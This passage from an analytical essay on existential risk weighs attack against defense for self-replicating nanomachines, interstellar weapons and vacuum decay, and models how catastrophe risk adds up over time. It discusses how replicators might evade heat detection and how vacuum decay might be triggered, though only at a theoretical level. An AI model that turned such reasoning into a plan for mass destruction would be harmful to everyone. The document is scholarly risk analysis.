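Copies can make the target much harder to destroy. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that something can have a real chance of surviving forever if the number of copies grows with the logarithm of time, which is very slow. Suppose each copy of an archive has a 10 percent chance of being lost each century, and the owners replace lost copies from the surviving ones. With one copy in the first century, three by the tenth, five by the hundredth, seven by the thousandth, and so on, the archive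 has a better than 80 percent chance of lasting forever.

This result holds only if the copies are destroyed independently of one another. An attacker who wants to destroy all of them will look for something they share, such as software or an atmosphere. Redundancy also protects some things better than others, since a book survives if any one of its seven copies does, but a person who dies is not replaced by the billions who survive.

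### Small causes with vast effects

An attacker who can use the energy stored in living matter hardly needs to bring any, just as a single match can burn down a forest because the energy is already in the trees. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) estimated that living matter holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy per square meter of land, at least ten times what strong sunlight delivers there in a day. The whole biosphere holds about 10^23 joules, as much as 1.6 million bombs the size of Castle Bravo would release.

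Self-replication could make destruction faster. Freitas considered nanomachines, microscopic robots built molecule by molecule, that could feed on living things and copy themselves. Nobody has built one. He estimated that the simplest would need about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in perhaps 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. The descendants of a single machine could consume the biosphere in about two hours if nothing slowed them down.

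Something always slows exponential growth. A bacterium that divided every 20 minutes would have descendants heavier than the Earth within two days, but bacteria run out of food, poison their surroundings or get eaten. This is only partly reassuring, because evolution selects organisms for leaving descendants and has never selected them for destroying everything else.

Defenses can replicate too, or people can build enough of them beforehand. Freitas gave a simple condition for a fixed force of defensive machines to stop the attackers from multiplying:

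defenders' mass ≥ (time to find and disable one attacker ÷ time an attacker takes to copy itself) × attackers' mass

If attackers copy themselves every 100 seconds and a defender needs 10 seconds to find and disable each one, defenders can hold back ten times their own mass of attackers. If a defender needs 1,000 seconds, perhaps because the attackers hide in soil, defenders need ten times the attackers' mass. Self-replication therefore helps whichever side is better at finding and disabling the other, and attackers gain most from it when nobody has prepared a defense.

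### Fragile bodies and backups

People may remain fragile even if machines become very tough. A human brain suffers lasting damage after a few minutes without oxygen, and an attacker that needs neither air nor food can make the surroundings deadly to people without harming itself. Defenders would have to keep everyone's surroundings within a narrow range of conditions at all times.

People could respond by protecting their bodies from within, which would make them much harder to kill without changing who they are. Freitas calculated that about 40 grams of hostile nanomachines could kill a person in one second, whereas a milligram would take about 60 years. He proposed putting 100 billion monitoring machines in each body to check every cell once a day. Together they would take up a tenth of a milliliter, and they should find a milligram of hostile nanomachines within about a thousandth of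 a second.

A backup may restore what was destroyed without preventing harm in the meantime. In 2015, researchers who had lost access to their seed bank in Syria made the first withdrawal from the seed vault on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen. They grew new plants and later returned fresh seeds to the vault. This saved the crop varieties because new plants of a variety could replace the old ones. A store of seeds and DNA might let people recreate a forest, but it would not feed anyone who depended on the forest while it grew back.

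Whether restoring people from copies would protect them depends on what counts as survival. Suppose a mature civilization could record a person's brain and build a working copy after the person died. Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, think what matters in survival is that memories and character continue, as they would in the copy. Others think a person is a particular living animal, so the copy would be somebody new and restoring everyone after an attack would not save those who had died.

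Hardened bodies would also have to be widely adopted. If 80 percent of people moved into them and an attack killed everyone else, the 20 percent death toll would still exceed Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. Governments could force people to change their bodies, but many people would regard that as a harm in itself. The fragility of living bodies is therefore a strong argument that destruction would keep a lasting advantage, unless defenses can protect people without changing their bodies.

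### Self-replicating nanomachines as a test

The engineer Eric Drexler described the danger of runaway nanomachines, often called "gray goo", in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He warned that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He proposed an "active shield" of defensive machines that would hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt germs.

In 1997 Bostrom asked on a mailing list whether active shields were feasible. He pointed out that if a shield were only a wall, an attacker might blow a hole in it using fewer resources than it would take to rebuild, then send machines into the unprotected interior. Anders Sandberg replied that living things have the same problem and solve it by keeping an immune system inside the skin. He thought active shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect, since immune systems work fairly well but use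 considerable energy.

#### The heat of a runaway attack

Freitas argued that waste heat would limit how fast nanomachines could consume the biosphere and would warn people of the attack. Every machine gives off heat as it builds another, and the Earth can lose only so much heat to space at a given temperature. If the machines keep the planet from getting any hotter than that, their last doubling takes at least:

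*t* = *E* ÷ (*R* − *S*)

Here *E* is the heat they release during the doubling, *R* is the rate at which the Earth radiates heat at that temperature, and *S* is the rate at which sunlight heats it. At an average temperature of 27°C, the difference between *R* and *S* is about 50,000 trillion watts. That is about 4,000 times humanity's rate of energy use in 1998, according to Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999).

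Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of nanomachines would release 100 megajoules. The last doubling would then take almost four months, and the whole stage in which heat limits growth would take about seven. Machines that warmed the planet by only 4°C, to avoid early detection, would need about 20 months. Slower machines would still have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of the biosphere each year to outpace regrowth.

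The assumption about heat is crucial. Plants release only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory. Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that an attacker trying to avoid detection would design for low heat, so a figure for machines that waste energy was a poor guide. Freitas's own formula shows how much this matters:

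| Heat released per kilogram built | Length of the heat-limited stage at 27°C |
|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 7 months |
| 10 megajoules | 3 weeks |
| 1 megajoule | 2 days |
| 0.1 megajoules | 6 hours |

Freitas expected early nanomachines to waste a lot of energy and knew of no design that came close to 0.1 megajoules. This reasonably supports his conclusion for the first decades of the technology. At maturity, however, the last row may apply, which would leave only six hours to organize a response.

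Peter McCluskey (2000) found another way around the heat limit. Attackers don't have to turn all living matter into machines, since cutting it into pieces would also kill it. If they converted 10 percent and broke up the rest, he suggested, destruction could spread about ten times as fast as Freitas calculated. The relevant figure is the least energy needed to kill the biosphere, which nobody in the debate calculated. Another participant doubted that heat sensors would detect the machines in time if attackers scattered them widely before letting them multiply. Scattering would also shorten the time the wind needs to carry the machines across the Earth, from about 30 days if they start in one place to about six hours if they start in 10,000 evenly spaced places.

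#### Whether a shield could win

Noticing an attack does not guarantee that defenders can stop it. McCluskey gave the examples of AIDS, wildfires and invasions, which people have often spotted early but failed to contain.

Freitas gave three reasons to expect defenders to win the fight itself. They can build their machines in advance, they can concentrate on fighting while the attackers also have to multiply and hide, and breaking a complicated machine is easier than building one. Finney found the third reason ironic, because people usually cite the ease of breaking things as an advantage for attackers. Both uses of the argument are sound, because a self-replicating weapon is also a complicated machine that can be broken in many ways. Freitas granted that once attackers stop multiplying and start destroying, only the advantage of preparation remains fully effective.

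One of his own examples shows how much the outcome depends on preparation. He imagined airborne nanomachines that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide and form a dust cloud. They could darken the sky completely in two days, and would go from blocking 1 percent of sunlight to blocking all of it in only three and a half hours. As a defense, he proposed a net of ultrafine fibers around the whole Earth. Small flying robots launched from a million sites would carry the net and sweep the atmosphere clean in 24 hours.

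The dust would build its own mass about every 46 minutes, so a day-long sweep would have to be nearly perfect. If one particle in a thousand slipped through, the survivors could return to full strength in a little over five hours. Freitas also described a version that would filter all the air in about 15 minutes. In that time the survivors would grow by only about 40 percent, so repeated sweeps would wipe them out even if each sweep missed a few particles. But the faster version needs about 44 million tonnes of netting instead of 4,400. The defense can win if people are willing to make that much netting and keep it ready.

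Freitas's most ambitious shield would inspect the cells of every plant, animal and fungus on Earth about once a year. Its 10^21 machines would occupy only about 1,000 cubic meters and use 10 gigawatts, about 0.1 percent of the power humanity used at the time. Finney objected that Freitas had matched some of the most advanced defenses imaginable against attackers less efficient than grass. By the time anyone could build such a shield, he wrote, gray goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over". This is an argument for a long protection lag, but it leaves open what would happen if both sides had mature technology, when the shield would exist but would face much more efficient attackers.

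*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later book by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reports his conclusion more cautiously, stating that effective countermeasures should be feasible but will take significant effort to develop and deploy.

#### The danger from the shield itself

A shield powerful enough to destroy any replicator could also destroy things it was meant to protect. The computer scientist Bill Joy warned in 2000 that an active shield might attack the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack its own body. Freitas preferred defensive machines that cannot copy themselves, which would limit the damage from a fault. But the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* that a shield will ultimately have to replicate to keep up with more sophisticated attackers. If he is right, the shield would carry some of the same risk as the replicators it is meant to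 stop.

Drexler's shields can also be classed as either protection or stabilization. A machine that destroys hostile replicators is ordinary protective technology. But a shield that has to inspect every cell needs access to every country, farm and human body, and some governments would refuse that access. If the shield could work only after a world authority overruled them, it would stabilize the vulnerability without closing it. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* discusses a version of the idea called "multipolar active shields", in which several parties run the defenses instead of one.

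### When defenders can no longer stay ahead

Defenders today often rely on having better technology than attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how they could lose that lead. The cost of training an AI system to a given level of performance keeps falling, so small groups can eventually build what only the largest companies could build before. The same savings let those companies train even better systems. As long as they stay ahead, they can use their stronger systems to find and fix weaknesses before others exploit them.

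The lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, because the leaders barely improve while everyone else catches up. Programs that recognize handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and hardly anyone gains from a better one. Pilz and colleagues conclude that near a ceiling, successful defense depends on whether the capability itself favors attack or defense.

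At technological maturity, every technology has reached its limit. The earlier formula for faster science multiplies large organizations' advantage over small groups by (1 + *g*)^*T*, because large organizations get new capabilities *T* years sooner. At maturity the growth rate *g* is close to zero, so this factor is close to 1 however long the delay, which leaves only the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities.

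Defenders might still have more resources. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large companies could run more copies of an AI system, or run them faster, even when nobody has a better one. In a fight between nanomachines, a thousandfold advantage in mass would let defenders win even if they took hundreds of times longer to disable an attacker than it took to copy itself. Greater resources help much less if the right defense does not exist. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, an AI system that predicts the behavior of proteins might be unable to find a cure for a poison designed by a somewhat weaker system.

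Some people in a mature civilization could also keep dangerous capabilities from others. Defenders would then keep their lead for as long as the restrictions held, which could be indefinitely. Because this lead depends on policing, it counts as stabilization.

### Different answers in different domains

No general argument settles whether destruction has the advantage at maturity, and the answer probably differs by type of attack. A few technologies are already close to their limits and give some idea of what the answer might be.

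Error-correcting codes and chemical explosives are both close to technological maturity. The best codes come very near the limit that Shannon proved, and they protect data from noise so efficiently that most people never notice them. With explosives, the attacker has the advantage locally. The strongest explosives in military use are less than twice as powerful as TNT, first made in 1863, yet there is still no cheap way to protect a crowd from a bomb in its midst. Civilization survives this because each bomb harms only the people near it.

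Self-replicating weapons remain the hardest case, but researchers could already gather several kinds of evidence about them. Chemists can measure how much heat molecular manufacturing releases as methods improve. If it stays above 10 megajoules per kilogram, a runaway attack would take weeks and be hard to hide. Progress toward 0.1 megajoules per kilogram would strengthen the argument that attackers have the advantage. Physicists could also calculate the minimum energy needed to disable living matter without converting it, which McCluskey identified as the missing figure.

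Biologists can use existing organisms, such as bacteria and the immune cells and viruses that kill them, to study whether defenders can find attackers faster than the attackers copy themselves. Sealed experiments with harmless species could measure how the time a defender needs depends on where the attackers hide and how rare they are. If that time rises steeply when attackers are scarce, defenders will struggle to remove the last few, which could then multiply again. Results from evolved organisms would not carry over exactly to designed ones, but they would replace some of the guesses in Freitas's condition with measurements.

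The most useful evidence on whether human bodies can be protected would come from defenses that work without identifying the threat, such as the air filters and respirators that already exist for pathogens. Bodies might be safe without being changed if people can extend such defenses to water, food and skin at a reasonable price. If each new threat still needs its own remedy, the fragility of bodies will be a stronger reason to think that destruction keeps the advantage. None of these defenses would help against vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy matter as it spread at nearly the speed of light, because no shield could react before it arrived.

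## Attack and defense between stars, and processes that would spread without limit

Vacuum decay is the most extreme example in a wider debate about whether technologically mature civilizations could protect themselves from one another. The distances between stars and galaxies help defenders because weapons take years or even millions of years to arrive, but distance helps much less against a process that keeps spreading by itself once started.

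In a 2026 presentation based on an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that a defender in a conflict between galaxies has a strong advantage if it prepares ahead of time. He imagines two technologically mature civilizations in neighboring galaxies, each of which has settled its whole galaxy and uses the energy of all its stars. The galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, about the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda, and nothing can cross that distance faster than light.

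### Lasers against moving targets

A laser attack gives no warning, because no signal can arrive before the light. Wiblin suggests that an attacker might combine lasers around many stars into a beam of 10^35 watts, about 1 percent of the Milky Way's starlight. Breaking up the Earth against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10^32 joules, so the beam could do it in about two milliseconds. Wiblin's figure of "a few microseconds" is hundreds of times too short.

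An anonymous online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that a beam would spread out too much over such a distance. The radius *r* of the spot it makes depends on the wavelength *λ*, the distance *L* and the width *D* of the mirror that sends it:

*r* = 1.22 × *λL* ÷ *D*

Focusing infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometer onto a spot the size of the Earth requires a mirror, or a synchronized array of mirrors, about 4.5 million kilometers wide. That is three times the width of the Sun, but much smaller than the critique's figure of at least 100 billion kilometers. The beam could destroy a planet even without such tight focus. Mirrors only 1,000 kilometers wide would make a spot 58 million kilometers across, and the Earth would still receive enough energy to break it up in about half a day.

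Movement is a much better defense. The attacker sees where a target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars and planets follow predictable paths, but a space habitat that changed its speed by one kilometer per second could be 17 light-years from where the attacker expected it. A beam wide enough to cover every place the habitat might be would be about a thousandth as bright as sunlight on Earth.

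Wiblin therefore recommends taking hydrogen out of the stars and using it to fuel billions of habitats on random, shifting orbits. He quotes Millidge's remark that attacking such a civilization would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". The critique rejects another of Millidge's suggestions, hiding behind black holes, because their gravity bends light around them and can focus it on whatever is behind them.

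### Projectiles and invasion fleets

A projectile can correct its aim on the way. It needs no explosives, since one kilogram moving at 90 percent of the speed of light carries almost twice the energy of the Castle Bravo bomb. But defenders who see the launch have time to prepare:

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy per kilogram, in megatons of TNT | Longest warning from 2.5 million light-years | Longest warning from 4.2 light-years |
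|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28 | 280,000 years | 5.6 months |
| 99% | 131 | 25,000 years | 15 days |
| 99.9% | 459 | 2,500 years | 1.5 days |

Wiblin gives 250,000 years for the first case, which is slightly too low. His conclusion also depends heavily on distance, because neighboring star systems could attack each other with far less warning than neighboring galaxies could. The last column shows the warning time for an attack from the nearest star to the Sun.

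Defenders can deflect a projectile without destroying it by heating one side with a laser until the escaping vapor pushes it off course. According to the critique, this would take a lot of energy. Changing the sideways speed of a billion-kilogram projectile by 25 meters per second would take an estimated 10^20 joules, and would make it miss by 100 kilometers if it were a light-hour away. But accelerating the projectile to 90 percent of light speed takes at least 10^26 joules, so even on the critique's figures the defender uses only about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

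A more serious problem for the defender is the number of projectiles an attacker could launch. If an attacker used 10^35 watts to launch one-tonne projectiles at 90 percent of light speed, and wasted 99 percent of the energy, it could still launch about 3 × 10^20 of them in a year, or roughly 27 billion for each of ten billion habitats. A defense that missed only one in a billion would let through 27 per habitat. The defender might have enough energy to deflect them all, but would also have to find and track each one. Missile defense has the same problem when both sides' arsenals grow. Wiblin grants that the monitoring system would have to work almost perfectly during a bombardment.

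An invasion fleet is easier to stop because it has to slow down, and Wiblin expects its engines to be visible for thousands of years. Braking from 90 percent of light speed, with exhaust moving at 10 percent of light speed, takes about 2.5 million tonnes of fuel for every tonne of ship. A magnetic sail could brake without fuel by pushing against the thin gas between galaxies, but according to the critique, it would give off detectable radiation. The surviving ships would then face a civilization with all its industry nearby, while their own supplies were millions of light-years away.

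#### Unequal opponents

The critique's most important objection is that Wiblin and Millidge assume equal opponents. A civilization that started a billion years earlier might control thousands of galaxies and could send far more projectiles than a single galaxy could track. Wiblin's argument applies to a mature civilization that has already dispersed, and he stresses that humanity is nothing like that. Everyone lives on one planet with an easily predicted orbit, so a hostile galactic civilization could destroy the Earth with one well-aimed beam.

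He is somewhat reassured that nobody has done so in the past billion years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since people could only find themselves on a planet that had escaped. It is stronger evidence about civilizations that would have waited for signs of technology, because those signs are so recent that their light has traveled only a few hundred light-years.

### Processes that need only one person to start them

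Spreading out protects people from weapons that somebody has to aim, but it also creates more places where somebody might start a process that nobody can stop. The main candidates are hostile self-replicating probes, strange matter and vacuum decay, which differ greatly in how well defenders could respond.

A self-replicating probe would travel to a star, build copies of itself from asteroids and send them on to other stars. If somebody programmed the probes to destroy any civilization they found, one launch could threaten a whole galaxy. Thirty-seven doublings would produce more than one probe for each of the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars. If each doubling took 1,000 years, the copying would take 37,000 years, much less than the million years a probe would need to cross the galaxy at a tenth of light speed.

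Defenders can find and destroy probes, so the outcome depends, as with self-replicating machines on Earth, on whether they can find probes faster than the probes copy themselves. A probe arriving in an inhabited system would have to build its first factory within range of the defenders' lasers, but in an empty system it could multiply for thousands of years before anyone noticed. Wiblin includes such probes in his account of war and thinks galaxy-wide monitoring could stop them. At technological maturity, defenders would already know every design the probes could choose, so even intelligent probes that studied the defenses and redesigned themselves would gain more from secrecy and numbers than from invention.

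Strange matter, Bostrom's example of a physics accident, would probably be easier to contain, if it exists. Physicists who reviewed the danger before an American particle collider opened in 2000 thought that a strangelet, a small piece of strange matter, would most likely have a positive charge and repel the nuclei of ordinary atoms. They also noted that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. Even a dangerous strangelet would have to touch ordinary matter to convert it, so the reaction could not cross empty space to other planets unless something threw pieces across. Strange matter is therefore more a threat to a single planet, and perhaps a weapon for probes to carry, than a process that would consume a galaxy by itself.

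Vacuum decay could cross empty space because empty space is what it would change.

### How empty space could decay

In modern physics, fields fill all of space, and particles are disturbances in them. The vacuum is the state with no particles, in which the fields have settled at a low energy, though perhaps not the lowest possible. If a lower one exists, the present vacuum is a "false vacuum", which is stable against small disturbances but not against a large enough one.

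*Destroying the universe*, a 2026 essay on whether anyone could trigger the decay, compares this to opening a bottle of soda. The gas would have less energy as bubbles, but making the surface of a bubble costs energy. Small bubbles dissolve again because they have a lot of surface for their volume, while large ones grow. A bubble of true vacuum works similarly. If its wall costs energy *σ* per unit of area and its interior releases energy *ε* per unit of volume, a bubble of radius *R* has energy:

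*E* = 4π*R*²*σ* − (4/3)π*R*³*ε*

The second term grows faster than the first, so a bubble with a radius larger than 2*σ*/*ε* keeps expanding. The energy it releases accelerates its wall to nearly the speed of light. Inside, the particles and forces that make chemistry possible would no longer exist in their present form. Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated in 1980 that the interior would probably collapse under its own gravity, leaving no chance for a new kind of life to develop there.

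The best-known reason to suspect our vacuum is false comes from the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, implies that the field's energy rises to a peak at a field strength of around 10^10 GeV, the energy equivalent of about 10 billion proton masses, and then falls below its present level. If this is right, the vacuum is metastable, meaning it can decay but would normally last far longer than the present age of the universe.

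The calculation is very sensitive to the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the vacuum is fully stable only if that mass is below 171.5 ± 0.4 GeV. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured value as 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV and concludes that nobody can yet rule out stability.

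The answer also depends on how physicists determine the mass. *Global analysis of a minimally extended scotogenic model* (2026) cites an analysis in which that measurement is 1.9 standard deviations from a stable vacuum. A more precise value, based on simulations of collisions, is 5.1 standard deviations away, but physicists are less sure how it relates to the mass in the theory.

All of these figures depend on the Standard Model still holding at energies about a million times higher than any collider has reached. An undiscovered particle that interacts with the Higgs field could make the vacuum stable. The scotogenic model, for example, adds a field partly for this purpose.

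### Whether anyone could trigger it

Triggering vacuum decay would take little energy. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated that the smallest bubble able to grow has about 500 joules, which an electric kettle uses in a quarter of a second. Triggering it would still be difficult because the energy must take the form of roughly 1,000 Higgs particles overlapping in a space billions of times smaller than a proton.

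Smashing two particles together with enough energy would almost never produce this. The chance falls exponentially with the number of Higgs particles required, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^434. Colliding many ordinary particles doesn't work either, because it makes a hot fireball, and heat tends to hold the Higgs field in its present state.

Strumia considers two ways around the problem and calls both futuristic and unrealistic. In one, at least 1,000 colliders would each aim a Higgs particle at the same point, although each particle would travel less than half a micrometer before it decayed. In the other, beams of electrons with a particular spin would produce Higgs particles from the vacuum until there were enough to start a bubble. In his simulation of the second method, a growing bubble formed using 20 million electrons and about 150 megajoules, roughly the energy in a gallon of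 gasoline.

Each electron would need about seven million times as much energy as a proton in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator in operation. At the acceleration rate that *Destroying the universe* assumes for muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron, the machine would be about 500 million kilometers long, more than three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Humanity cannot build such a machine now, but a mature civilization might be able to. Strumia chose favorable values and made several approximations, and he says only a full computation can establish whether the method would work.

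Some physicists have argued that tiny black holes might also start the decay, but Strumia thinks the process would still be far too slow to matter. *Destroying the universe* puts the probability that his side is right at 80 percent. Making such black holes by colliding two particles would probably take accelerators and energy on the scale of a galaxy.

#### What cosmic rays rule out

In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees raised the possibility that an experiment could trigger vacuum decay. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the far future of the universe, says they rejected the possibility for any foreseeable technology because cosmic rays had already collided at higher energies without harm. The argument still works for colliders, since the most energetic cosmic ray ever detected would have hit a stationary proton with about 50 times the collision energy of the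 Large Hadron Collider.

The survival of the universe so far is good evidence that present experiments are safe, but weak evidence about what a mature civilization could do with a machine that brings together thousands of particles in a carefully arranged state. Strumia calculates that nature has never produced a collision among 1,000 cosmic rays at the necessary energy.

#### What physicists think

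Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists about the danger and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6 percent chance that our vacuum is metastable, but seven gave at least 70 percent and seven gave 10 percent or less. The other six said 50 percent, often because they thought nobody could know.

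The second question was whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 respondents said there was no chance, while five put the chance at 90 percent or more. The paper reports an average of 18.8 percent, which must be a mistake, because those five answers alone would make the average at least 22.5 percent. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared journalists would use the results to attack current experiments. Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear may have led some respondents to give lower figures.

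Neither side gave a decisive argument. Several who answered zero said that if anyone could cause the decay, it would already have happened in the hot early universe. But heat helps to stabilize the Higgs field, so the early universe is a poor test of what a cold, precisely arranged experiment could do. Those with the highest estimates said that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow, but those laws allow a black hole heavier than all the matter in the observable universe, and nobody could collect enough matter to make one.

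*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that a mature civilization could trigger decay at about 25 percent, combining roughly 10 percent for the Higgs field with 16 percent for other instabilities that a theory of quantum gravity might reveal. The 16 percent is the product of an 80 percent chance that such an instability exists and a 20 percent chance that anyone could use it, and the essay presents both as guesses. The Higgs estimate leaves out Strumia's electron beams, so a full computation of that method could raise or lower it.

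### A safe galaxy with an unsafe universe

Wiblin could be right about war even if vacuum decay is possible. His argument concerns whether one prepared civilization can destroy another using a reasonable amount of resources, while the danger from vacuum decay depends on whether anybody, anywhere, can start it. Moving habitats, early warning, lasers and retaliation would all be useless against an expanding bubble. *Vacuum Decay*, a shorter account of the physicists' survey, compares the process to a bomb because starting it would take far less energy than it releases and reversing it may be impossible.

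The motives differ too. Wiblin thinks that wars between galaxies would be rare because the attacker would use more resources than it could gain, with a possible exception for attackers who value destruction for its own sake. Bostrom's term for such attackers is the apocalyptic residual. They would have to overcome a whole galaxy's defenses if they used ordinary weapons, but would need only one working machine to start vacuum decay. Somebody might also start the decay by accident, or while trying to use it. Strumia discusses whether people could control a bubble and extract energy from it, a possibility that would give even well-meaning civilizations a reason to experiment.

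Unknown physics could change either conclusion. If people could travel through wormholes, hypothetical shortcuts through space, an attacker might send one end of a wormhole inside a small probe and bring an army through once the probe arrived. The defender could move reinforcements the same way, so it is unclear who would gain more. New physics might also show that the vacuum is stable, which would remove the most extreme danger.

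#### Outrunning the bubble

A ship could not escape a bubble just by moving away quickly. If two ships leave the same place in opposite directions at 70 percent of light speed, they separate at 94 percent of light speed as measured from either ship, so a bubble that started at one could still catch the other. But the expansion of the universe is accelerating. A bubble that started today more than about 17 billion light-years away would never reach the Earth, because the space between would grow too fast. In about 100 billion years, expansion will have cut off the Milky Way and its nearest neighbors from all other galaxies. They would then be safe from new bubbles that started elsewhere, but not from those that started within the group.

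*Destroying the universe* models settlers spreading outward from the Milky Way at almost the speed of light, with those in some galaxies triggering decay as soon as they arrived. When the expected number of triggers within reach, *N*, is large, the bubbles never reach about 12/*N* of the settled galaxies. With 1,000 expected triggers, about 1.2 percent escape. These galaxies are all near the edge of the settled region, where the bubbles behind them can never catch up.

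If settlers travel more slowly, they may still stay ahead, provided that each new settlement needs a long time before it can trigger decay. Let *v* be the speed of settlement, *c* the speed of light, *T* the delay before a settlement can trigger decay, and *H* the universe's expansion time, about 14 billion years. The model implies that the outermost settlers escape if:

*v*/*c* > *e*^(−*T*/*H*)

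If the delay is a billion years, settlers must spread at more than 93 percent of light speed. If it is a million years, which seems more plausible for an already mature civilization, they must exceed 99.99 percent. At lower speeds, the bubbles can overtake even the outermost settlers, and the share of galaxies that escape falls exponentially as the number of triggers grows.

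## How the risk from a lasting vulnerability adds up over time

Even a small yearly risk of catastrophe becomes a near certainty if it lasts long enough. The hazard rate *h* is the probability per year that a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. A civilization that lasts *t* years has to get through each of them in turn, so at a constant hazard rate its chance of survival is (1 − *h*)^*t*. For small *h* this is very close to *e*^(−*ht*), and the chance of catastrophe is therefore:

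1 − *e*^(−*ht*)

At 1 percent a year, the cumulative risk is 18 percent over a 20-year protection lag, 63 percent over a century and 99.995 percent over a millennium.

Shortening the lag before protection arrives lowers the total risk. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, cutting the lag from 60 years to 40 reduces the total chance of catastrophe from 45 to 33 percent. If the vulnerability is permanent, any constant annual risk above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually, however long people delay the dangerous technology. Bostrom notes that many people would still want the delay, and it could do more than postpone the danger if civilization is getting better at handling such technologies.

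### When survival can last forever

A civilization can survive indefinitely if the hazard rate falls fast enough. Let *H* be the sum of the hazard rate over all future years. The chance of never having a catastrophe is *e*^(−*H*), which is above zero only if *H* is finite.

Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and falls continuously, halving every century. Then *H* is 0.01 × 100 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44, and the chance of surviving forever is 24 percent. If the hazard instead stays constant within each century and halves at the end of it, *H* is 2 and the chance is 14 percent.

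A hazard can fall toward zero too slowly to keep *H* finite. If it drops to half its starting level after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on, *H* grows without limit. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 percent, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *what is existential security*, gives a more hopeful example. If the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) is 1 percent in the first century and falls by a tenth every century after that, humanity has a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering one. If the risk stays at 1 percent a century, humanity lasts 100 centuries on average. The post adds that a constant risk can be acceptable if it is tiny and the future is finite. A risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds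 up to about 1 percent over a trillion years.

### How many people could act, and how many would

For type-1 vulnerabilities, the hazard depends on how many people can use the weapon and how likely each of them is to do so. Sotos built a model from these two numbers. *E* people, groups or states each control a means of ending technical civilization, and each has a probability *P* of using it in any given year, on purpose or by accident. Civilization ends the first time anyone does. Its chance of lasting *y* years is:

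(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

The hazard rate is therefore about *E* × *P*, and the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (*EP*) years. For nuclear weapons, Sotos sets *E* at about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For the median to reach 1,000 years, each leader's chance of starting a civilization-ending war must be no more than 0.035 percent a year.

Biotechnology could make *E* much larger. To estimate how many people could use some future genetic technique as a weapon, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which some 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. He also thinks that a few innovations could quickly give 10,000 people the necessary ability. His formula gives these median survival times in years:

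| People able to do it | Each has a 1 in 10 million chance per year | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 690 | 6,900 | 69,000 |
| 180,000 | 39 | 390 | 3,900 |
| 1.56 million | 4.5 | 45 | 450 |

The longest time is about 15,000 times the shortest, and nobody knows which figure for *P* is right. The counts of authors measure how many people have the skills, and Sotos grants that far fewer actually engineer organisms today. But he imagines a future in which 200,000 hospitals employ a million people to write genetic programs and package them into viruses for treating cancer. If any one of them could end civilization, keeping the risk below 1 percent over ten years would require each person's chance of doing so to be less than one in a billion per year. Better defenses reduce *E*, because an attack that defenders can stop no longer counts.

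If *E* grows over time, the catastrophe tends to come sooner. A median time to catastrophe of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of capable people grows by 1 percent a year. Sotos warns that such growth cannot continue for long without giving absurd results.

He also suggests that his model could explain why astronomers see no other civilizations. After 80 times the median survival time, only about one civilization in 10^24 would be left. With a million capable people and a one in a billion chance each per year, reaching that point would take 56,000 years. The explanation works only if practically every civilization keeps facing such a risk for that long, so even a small minority that found protection would undermine it.

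Sotos was generalizing a 2013 model by Joshua Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills half the population on average. At the starting population, that means 1,000 attacks a year. The first would come within about nine hours, so civilizational devastation, by Bostrom's threshold, would probably happen on the first day. Cooper found that humanity would still take 8,000 years to fall below 4,000 people, because each attack also reduces the number of possible attackers.

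### Halving the apocalyptic residual

In Sotos's model, halving the number of people willing to attack halves the hazard rate, but Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from type-1 vulnerabilities by only about 5 or 10 percent.

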